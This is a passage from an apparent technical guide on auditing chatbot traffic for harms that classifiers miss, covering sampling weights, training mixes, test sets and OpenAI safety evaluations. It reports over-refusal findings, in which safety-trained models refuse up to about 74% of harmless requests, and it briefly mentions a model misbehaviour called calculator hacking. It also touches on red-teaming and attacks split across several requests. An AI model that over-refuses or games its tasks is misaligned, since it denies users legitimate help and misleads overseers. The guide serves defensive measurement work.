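1. Write down why the flaggers missed it. Here, each request looked harmless without the others.
2. Search for the same wording, and separately for the same method on other topics. A prompt for an LLM judge might ask whether the answers would be harmful if someone put them together.
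3. Read a batch of the results, including some that the judge considers weak matches.
4. Rewrite the search using both the new finds and the false alarms.
5. Stop when a set number of readings, say 200, produces nothing new.

The second step matters because a search for similar wording, like the one Velipasaoglu and colleagues tried, may return only more bank messages. A search for the same method could also find someone using it to assemble a harassment campaign or instructions for a weapon.

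The published evidence for guided search in chatbot logs is thin. After launching Claude's ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations that used it. Anthropic also ran Clio on political conversations before that year's US elections. Staff then looked through Clio's clusters for harms they hadn't expected. Most of the election activity they removed was general campaigning, which Anthropic's policy already prohibited. These case studies show that the method can find violations, but they don't compare its yield with that of random reading over the same number of hours.

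Red-teaming provides examples before any user has caused the harm, without anyone reading private conversations. OpenAI's red-teamers found that its moderation classifier gave high hate scores to text containing a "#", probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. It also misclassified "I hate black cats!" as racial hatred. The team wrote synthetic examples to correct both faults. But red-teamers find only the problems they think to test for, and their success doesn't show how often users try the same things. A team should search its logs for each new attack before deciding how many examples of it to label.

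### Dividing 10,000 labels a week

The example service uses all 10,000 of its weekly labels on flagged conversations. It could reasonably start by moving 4,000 of them to exploration.

| Stream | Labels | Harmful conversations found |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the flagged queue | 6,000 | 3,600 |
| Random draw from unflagged conversations | 2,000 | 4 |
| Unflagged conversations marked by an LLM judge | 1,000 | 120 |
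| Clusters, leads and reviewers' hunches | 1,000 | 30 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,754 |

The first three yields are based on rates from earlier examples. The 30 is a guess that assumes a 3% yield, and the team should replace it with its own figure after a few weeks.

The team now finds 154 harmful conversations that the flaggers missed, compared with none before, and after ten weeks it would have about 1,500. The total number of harmful conversations falls from 6,000 to 3,754, so a manager who judges reviewers by confirmed harms will see this as a failure. However, the lost examples would mainly be of harms for which the team already has thousands of labels. Because the 6,000 flagged conversations reviewed are drawn at random, the team can still estimate the classifier's precision to within about one percentage point.

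This split works only if the flags are used solely for training and measurement. If someone must also use them to decide whether to suspend an account or help a user in danger, the 4,000 unread flags can't wait. The team needs extra reviewers, or an LLM judge that picks out urgent cases. The team should still draw the 6,000 training labels at random, since the urgent cases would be another selected sample.

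The random audit gets 2,000 labels because a smaller one would give a very wide interval for recall, even after pooling several weeks. The judge gets only half of the targeted labels because it can become another flagger with its own blind spots. For every label, the team should record which stream selected the conversation and, if known, the probability of selection. Conversations chosen on a hunch have no known selection probability, so they can be used for training but not to estimate M.

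The team should change the split as results come in. If the random audit finds two cases of the same unfamiliar harm in a month, that harm may occur around 250 times a week, and moving several hundred labels from the flagged queue to a search for more cases would make sense. If the judge's yield falls from 12% to 2%, the team should check why. The retrained classifier may now flag those harms itself, in which case the labels can go to clusters and new leads. But the judge's model may have changed, or users may have found wording that the judge doesn't recognise.

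A new chatbot version or a major new feature is a reason to explore more for a few weeks, because earlier audits covered a different system. The team could move 2,000 labels from the flagged queue and divide them between the random audit and the clusters. If recall then stays steady for several months, the team could halve the random audit and pool its results over twice as long a period, which would also intrude less on users' privacy.

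When the flagged queue backs up, the random audit will be the easiest stream to cut, because it produces almost no confirmed harms. The team can protect it by having reviewers read that day's random conversations before any flagged ones, which is how Lykouris and Weng protected their exploration queue.

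## Training and testing on the combined data

After a few months of audits and searches, the team at the example service has labels for three kinds of conversation: those a flagger marked, those drawn at random, and those found by searching. The team wants to use this data to measure harm and to train models, and the two uses require different proportions of each kind.

### Merging the streams

1. Keep one row per conversation, even if several streams selected it.
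2. Besides the stream and the chance of selection, record whether any flagger had marked it and which versions of the chatbot, flaggers and policy were in use.
3. When the policy changes, relabel older conversations or leave them out.
4. Set aside the test conversations before anyone trains on the rest.
5. Give each row a measurement weight and, separately, a training weight.

If a conversation could have entered the data through two independent random draws, with chances p and q, its chance of entering through at least one was 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). For example, if the audit had a 5.05% chance of selecting it and a draw from its topic cluster had a 0.5% chance, the combined chance is about 5.5% and the weight is 18.1.

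Conversations that a reviewer found on a hunch get no measurement weight, because the random audit already represents the harms they contain and adding them would count those harms twice.

Engineers should drop most near-copies, such as the same spam request from fifty accounts, from the training data because they add little. They should keep all the copies for measurement, because each one is a real conversation.

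### Weights for the stratified audit

A measurement weight is an inverse-probability weight. For the audit in which an LLM judge sorted conversations into groups beforehand, the weight is the size of each group divided by the number of conversations labelled in that group.

| Group | Conversations | Labelled | Weight | Harmful ones found | Weighted harmful total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
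| Unflagged, marked by the judge | 9,900 | 500 | 19.8 | 60 | 1,188 |
| Unflagged, not marked | 980,100 | 1,500 | 653.4 | 1 | 653 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 12,000 | | 6,061 | 7,841 |

The weights of all 12,000 labelled conversations should add up to 1,000,000. If they don't, someone has lost a group or counted one twice. If reviewers read only 6,000 of the flagged conversations, as they do under the 10,000-label budget, each one gets a weight of 1.67 instead of 1.

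The one harmful conversation from the unmarked group has a weight of 653, about 8% of the total harmful weight of 7,841. If the team tests a new classifier on this data, its estimated recall will be about 8 percentage points higher if it catches that conversation than if it misses it.

The effective sample size summarises this problem. It is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average:

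(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for the 6,061 harmful examples is 7,841² / 456,454, or about 135. The 6,000 flagged examples are still very informative about flagged harm, but they can't make up for how little the team knows about unflagged harm.

### Clipping and doubly robust estimates

Engineers often clip very large weights, which means replacing any weight above a limit with the limit itself. With a limit of 100, the lone conversation's share of the harmful weight falls from 8% to 1.4%, and the effective sample size rises from 135 to about 1,340.

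Clipping also introduces bias. Each unmarked conversation now represents 100 others instead of 653, so on average the estimate includes only 15% of the harm in that group. Estimated misses fall from 1,841 to 1,288, and estimated recall rises from 77% to 82% although the flaggers haven't changed. The prevalence estimate can be too high, because clipping also shrinks the weights of the harmless conversations and the total weight falls from 1,000,000 to 169,900. An engineer who divides by that total will get a prevalence of 4.3% instead of 0.8%.

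Clipping reduces the weight of conversations that neither the flaggers nor the judge recognised, which are the ones the audit was meant to count. For measurement, it is better to keep the full weights and report the wide interval. Reading more unmarked conversations would reduce the weights without adding bias.

A doubly robust estimate is another way to gain precision. It starts with a model's predictions for every conversation and uses the labelled sample to correct them. If m is the predicted chance that a conversation is harmful, y is its label (1 or 0) and w is its weight, then

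estimated harm = sum of m over all conversations + sum of w × (y − m) over labelled ones

Suppose the predictions for the 980,100 unmarked conversations add up to 400. The predictions for the 1,500 that reviewers read add up to 0.9, and the reviewers found one harmful conversation among them. The correction is 653.4 × (1 − 0.9), or about 65, so the estimate for this group is 465. Weighting alone gave 653. The new estimate is lower because the sample happened to contain more suspicious-looking conversations than average.

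The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are right. An audit's weights are known, so bad predictions only make the estimate less precise, provided the model making them wasn't trained on the audited labels. Flagged-only data has no labels below the threshold, so the estimate there depends entirely on the predictions.

The method helps least with unfamiliar harms. If the model gave the one harmful conversation a near-zero probability of being harmful, the correction for it is still about 653 and the interval stays wide.

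### Whether training should mirror traffic

A training set that mirrored the example service's traffic would contain about 78 harmful conversations in every 10,000, but developers usually include far more. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which refusals of harmful requests made up about 5% of the training examples, which was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of such requests.

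A training example is useful to the extent that it prevents harm, which depends on how common and severe the harm is and how much the model still has to learn about it. A training set therefore doesn't generally need to match traffic, although a measurement has to represent conversations in the proportions found there.

As a starting point, assume that the model's failure rate on each harm is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples for that harm. If N is the weekly number of requests that could lead to the harm and s is its severity, the remaining damage is proportional to the sum of N × s / n over all harms. For a fixed total number of examples, this sum is smallest when n is proportional to √(N × s).

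Suppose that each week the service gets 5,000 openly worded requests for help with fraud and 50 questions that could lead it to give a dangerously wrong medicine dose, and that the team considers a wrong dose 20 times as bad as helping with fraud.

| Rule for the training mix | Fraud examples per dose example |
|---|---|
| Mirror traffic | 100 |
| Square root of traffic | 10 |
| Traffic × severity | 5 |
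| Square root of traffic × severity | 2.2 |
| Equal coverage of each harm | 1 |

The 1/n assumption is crude and leaves out anything the model learns about one harm from examples of another. Severity scores are also debatable. But every rule except the first moves the mix towards the rarer harm, and the team can compare two or three of them on a test set. Equal coverage is the natural choice if the team doesn't trust its estimates of N, which will often be true for harms the flaggers miss.

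The team may have too few real dose conversations to fill its share of the training data. Repeating each one hundreds of times would teach the chatbot to recognise those particular transcripts, so writers should produce varied versions instead. The data also needs harmless conversations in the same indirect wording. Without them, Karne's retrained classifier learned to treat the wording itself as a sign of harm.

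Changing the mix also changes what a classifier's scores mean. If half its training examples are harmful, a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a conversation from that mix is harmful. In traffic where only 0.78% of conversations are harmful, the same score means a chance of about 7%, even if the mix differs from traffic only in its ratio of harmful to harmless conversations. Engineers should therefore set the threshold using measurement weights, whatever mix they trained on.

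### When correcting the bias makes training worse

Using the measurement weights in training as well may seem safer, because the model would then learn from something like real traffic. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) tested this idea in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. Active learning leaves the training data unrepresentative of the population, and they devised weights that remove this bias. They also proved that if the selection method can never pick some examples, the weighted estimate omits exactly those examples' share of the total error. The flagged-only estimate of 6,000 harmful conversations has the same gap.

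The weights improved linear regression, a simple model that fits a straight line. Neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained to classify small images of digits and clothing, did about as well with the weights as without them or slightly worse, even though the weights had removed the bias as intended.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible model fits its training examples too closely, so its error on them is lower than on new data. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the error look higher. Removing the second bias leaves the first uncorrected. Simple models overfit much less, so the correction helps them.

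Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence a deep network early in training but matter less and less as training continues, provided the network can separate the training examples correctly. Once the network classifies an example correctly and with confidence, its error on that example is close to zero, so even a weight of 653 has little effect. Some standard techniques for limiting overfitting restored part of the effect, but how much depended on settings unrelated to the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a theoretical account of why the effect fades.

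These networks were much smaller than a chatbot. Developers also often fine-tune a chatbot with only a few passes through the data, so large weights could still have a strong effect when training stops. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that badly calibrated weights can destabilise training or overemphasise narrow signals. A single conversation with a weight of 653 would be a very narrow signal.

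The team should choose the training mix deliberately, without using the measurement weights. For testing, Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights, because a finished model is no longer being fitted to the examples and correcting the bias has little downside.

### Which examples teach a large model most

Recent experiments on language models give conflicting results on whether careful selection is worth the effort. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of answers, with a judge's preferred answer marked in each pair. They compared random pairs with pairs selected using the model's own uncertainty. Selection gave little or no improvement in harmlessness, helpfulness or instruction-following, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did keep one fragile model, Gemma-2B, from losing general ability in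 some runs.

Selecting prompts that the model had actually failed on worked better. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided harmful prompts into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every prompt with the same one-sentence refusal. For all three models they tested, fewer attacks succeeded after training on the failures than after training on the prompts already refused. They then used the model's internal activations to rank examples by how far its own answer was from a safe one. When they added safety examples equal to 1% of the training data, attacks on Llama-3-8B succeeded 14% of the time on average with examples chosen by this ranking and 59% with random ones.

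This is a further argument against flagged-only data. In Karne's experiment, every classifier caught more of the requests that the chatbot already refused, which seem to be the least useful for training it. However, none of these experiments sampled live traffic. They drew their random examples from collections assembled for training, whereas a random conversation from the example service is almost always harmless.

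Training on failures alone has a serious side effect. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) had models answer each of 5,000 adversarial prompts 64 times and kept the prompts that sometimes but not always drew a harmful answer. They trained on either the hardest half of these or a random half. In some versions, they alternated the harmful prompts with an equal number of harmless ones that look like attacks. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows.

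| Training examples | Successful attacks | Refused: harmless, resembling an attack | Refused: ordinary harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half plus harmless lookalikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus harmless lookalikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused about a third of ordinary harmless requests. Adding harmless examples that resembled attacks reversed much of the increase in refusals, but refusal rates stayed well above their starting levels. Choosing the hardest prompts further reduced successful attacks, but the model also refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks.

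The best ratio of safety examples to examples against over-refusal probably differs between models. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried 15 combinations and settled on 1,200 of each. A team can run a similar search on its own validation data, which must be separate from the final test set.

Selection bias can also return when a team produces the corrected answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) had a model generate its own refusals to harmful political prompts. The simple version of the method tried each prompt once and silently dropped the 8,009 prompts, or 20% of the pool, that didn't yield usable training data. Further attempts reduced the losses to 79 prompts. The lost prompts are likely to be the ones the model handles worst, so a team should count the prompts it loses between the labelled conversations and the finished training set, and have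 people write the missing answers.

### Building a test set

A test set made of flagged conversations can make a new classifier look much better than it is. Suppose the classifier catches 5,700 of the 6,000 flagged harmful conversations, a recall of 95%. It also catches 20 of the 60 harmful conversations that the judge marked and misses the one from the unmarked group. With measurement weights, it catches 5,700 + 20 × 19.8, or 6,096, of an estimated 7,841 harmful conversations, a recall of 78%. This is only slightly higher than the 77% recall of the flaggers it would replace.

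OpenAI has measured the same problem in chatbot tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues drew conversations uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one, which automated graders then labelled. They compared forecasts from this random sample with forecasts from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The comparison covered kinds of disallowed content whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. Forecasts from the random sample had the correct direction in 12 of 13 cases, while those from the Challenging Prompts were correct in 7 of 13, which is about chance.

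The random sample was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, a misbehaviour that was 21 times as common as predicted. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the test environment and the live service, such as how tools behaved. The sample also excluded users who had opted out of training, business accounts and conversations with attachments. All the researchers worked at OpenAI, but they finalised the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates.

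A random sample alone is not enough, because it contains so few harmful conversations. The test set needs three parts:

- Randomly drawn conversations, with their weights, to estimate rates.
- Difficult cases for each known harm, to compare versions on harms too rare for the random sample.
- Harmless requests, including ones that look suspicious, to measure needless refusals.

Developers can use synthetic difficult cases for harms with hardly any real examples. In 2026, OpenAI wrote synthetic prompts for its voice models to cover rare situations, and cautioned that the scores do not measure safety across all production traffic.

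Researchers have had some success in making the random part more efficient. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, used a model that takes little compute to run to choose which test examples to label, then weighted each example to correct for how it was chosen. On text classification, this typically reduced the error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling. The method did badly in one case where many of the dataset's labels were wrong.

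Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that weighting examples individually no longer beat random sampling when models wrote out their answers. If the model used to predict difficulty wrongly rated an example as easy, that example had a small chance of selection but a huge weight, and a few such examples dominated the result. Sorting the examples into groups and sampling at random within each worked better, saving 23% of the labels on average. The tests used academic benchmarks with known answers, where errors are far more common than harm is in chatbot traffic. Still, the result favours the simpler stratified audit over giving every conversation its own selection probability.

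### Keeping test conversations out of training

A model that has trained on a test conversation may handle it well without having learned anything general. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because if one person makes ten similar fraud requests and eight go into training, the other two are no longer a fair test. The team should put all of a user's conversations in either the training set or the test set, and do the same with each cluster of near-identical conversations. Adjusting a judge's prompt or a classifier's threshold until the score improves also counts as training.

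Audit finds are scarce and would be valuable for both training and testing, but a system can't be fairly tested on conversations it was trained on. One solution is to test on them first and train on them afterwards. The team measures the current system on this week's random audit and records the result. It can then train on those conversations, because a fresh random sample next week will be used to test the retrained version. The team should also keep a fixed part of the audit, perhaps a quarter, out of training so that it can compare several versions on the same conversations. It will need to replace this set from time to time as users' behaviour changes and retention periods run out.

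When the chatbot changes, the old transcripts no longer show how it would respond, so engineers have to generate new replies and get them labelled, as Williams and colleagues did. A classifier that reads only the user's messages can reuse the old labels for harmful requests, but not the labels for model failures.

### OpenAI's sensitive conversations

OpenAI's work on users in distress shows how much results can differ between the two kinds of test. On October 3, 2025, the company updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental-health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports how common the conversations in each area are, how the old and new models scored on a hard test, and how much poor responses fell in production.

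| | Mental health | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Acceptable responses on the hard test, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Acceptable responses on the hard test, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Estimated fall in poor responses in production | 65% | 65% | 80% |

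The mental-health prevalence figures cover only psychosis and mania, and the self-harm figure for users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI says all of these estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. It acknowledges that getting useful recall from its detection system means accepting false alarms, but does not report the recall.

On the mental-health test, unacceptable responses fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in production. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% on the test and about 80% in production. For self-harm, it was 61% on the test, slightly less than in production. The hard tests therefore showed the right direction each time but did not reliably show the size of the improvement in production.

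That is partly because of how OpenAI made the tests. Like the later tests for GPT-6 Astra, they consist of cases that existing models handled badly, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same warning that their error rates don't represent average traffic. Such a test favours the newer model. If two equally good models each failed on a random 10% of conversations, a test made from the first model's failures would give it a score of 0% and the second a score of 90%. This effect clearly doesn't explain all of OpenAI's improvement, since the production estimates and the clinicians' ratings improved too. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the newer model than from the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

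OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests only as part of this work. The August model launched before these tests existed, and OpenAI ran them on it afterwards. Before the tests were added, a model could pass the baseline while giving unacceptable answers in half of the difficult conversations about emotional reliance.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) deals with risks that become clear only over several messages or separate conversations. In difficult long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred.

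In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported results from hard tests alongside forecasts from a uniform random sample of traffic. On the hard test for sexual content, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.948 and its predecessor 0.944, so a team that ran only that test would have had no reason to look at sexual content. From the random sample, however, OpenAI forecast that violations would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. It also forecast a fall in poor mental-health responses, from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be noise, because OpenAI used a lenient significance test and didn't correct for checking many categories.

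For the August update, the test results disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the new version of Sol scored 0.901 on simulated self-harm conversations, down from 0.967 for the model it replaced. Online experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI said it would investigate the difference. The simulated users were deliberately adversarial, so the model may have become worse in situations that rarely arise. The online measurements may also have missed some failures. In September, the card for GPT-6 Astra added a chart that plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and OpenAI reported that Astra improved on both.

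### Checking that the repair is working

The team can follow three measures after it starts training on the combined data.

**Recall by harm type.** The team needs a separate recall figure for each harm it is trying to fix, because total recall can rise when the flaggers get better at catching a common harm they already caught. For rare harms, the team has to pool audit results from several weeks. The table shows quarterly totals for fraud that users request in pieces, taken from a random audit of 2,000 unflagged conversations a week.

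| | Before retraining | Two quarters later |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed among flagged conversations, per week | 50 | 400 |
| Found by the random audit in the quarter | 13 | 2 |
| Estimated misses per week | 495 | 76 |
| Recall | 9% | 84% |
| 95% interval for recall | 6% to 16% | 59% to 98% |

The intervals are wide but don't overlap, so the improvement is real. The estimated total has fallen only from 545 to 476, so people are still making these requests and the classifier is catching them. To find out whether the chatbot has also improved, the team would need to estimate how many of those conversations are model failures. The number of flagged failures can fall much faster than the true number of failures, as in the earlier dashboard example.

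With the suggested budget, the share of new training examples that no flagger had marked is 4%, or 154 of the 3,754 harmful conversations found each week. According to the stratified audit, such misses make up about 23% of all harm, so the training set would still under-represent them unless engineers gave them more weight. The team should record whether a flagger had marked each conversation when it was selected, because a later version of the flagger may catch conversations that were missed at the time.

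If the share falls and the random audit also finds fewer misses, the flaggers have probably learned to catch those harms. If the share falls but the audit finds as many misses as before, the search has narrowed, perhaps because the judge keeps returning the same kind of conversation. A rising share doesn't prove success, since one lead could supply hundreds of nearly identical examples. Counting the distinct harms among the examples shows whether this has happened.

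The random audit can measure how often the model refuses harmless requests with almost no extra work, because reviewers already read about 1,996 harmless conversations a week. If they find 20 needless refusals, the rate is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%. The team should also test the model on harmless requests that resemble the harms it was just trained on, because new refusals are likely to appear there first.

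Every safety score should be reported with the refusal rate. In *Safety for Whom?*, training on harmful political prompts reduced unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26% to 0.1%, but the same model's refusals on a test of harmless requests rose from 2% to 74%. Adding harmless examples near the boundary reduced needless refusals on a separate set of political prompts from 33% to 4%, while correct refusals fell from 92% to 88%. A team has to decide whether such a trade is acceptable for each harm, since a four-point drop in correct refusals matters much more for suicide than for spam.
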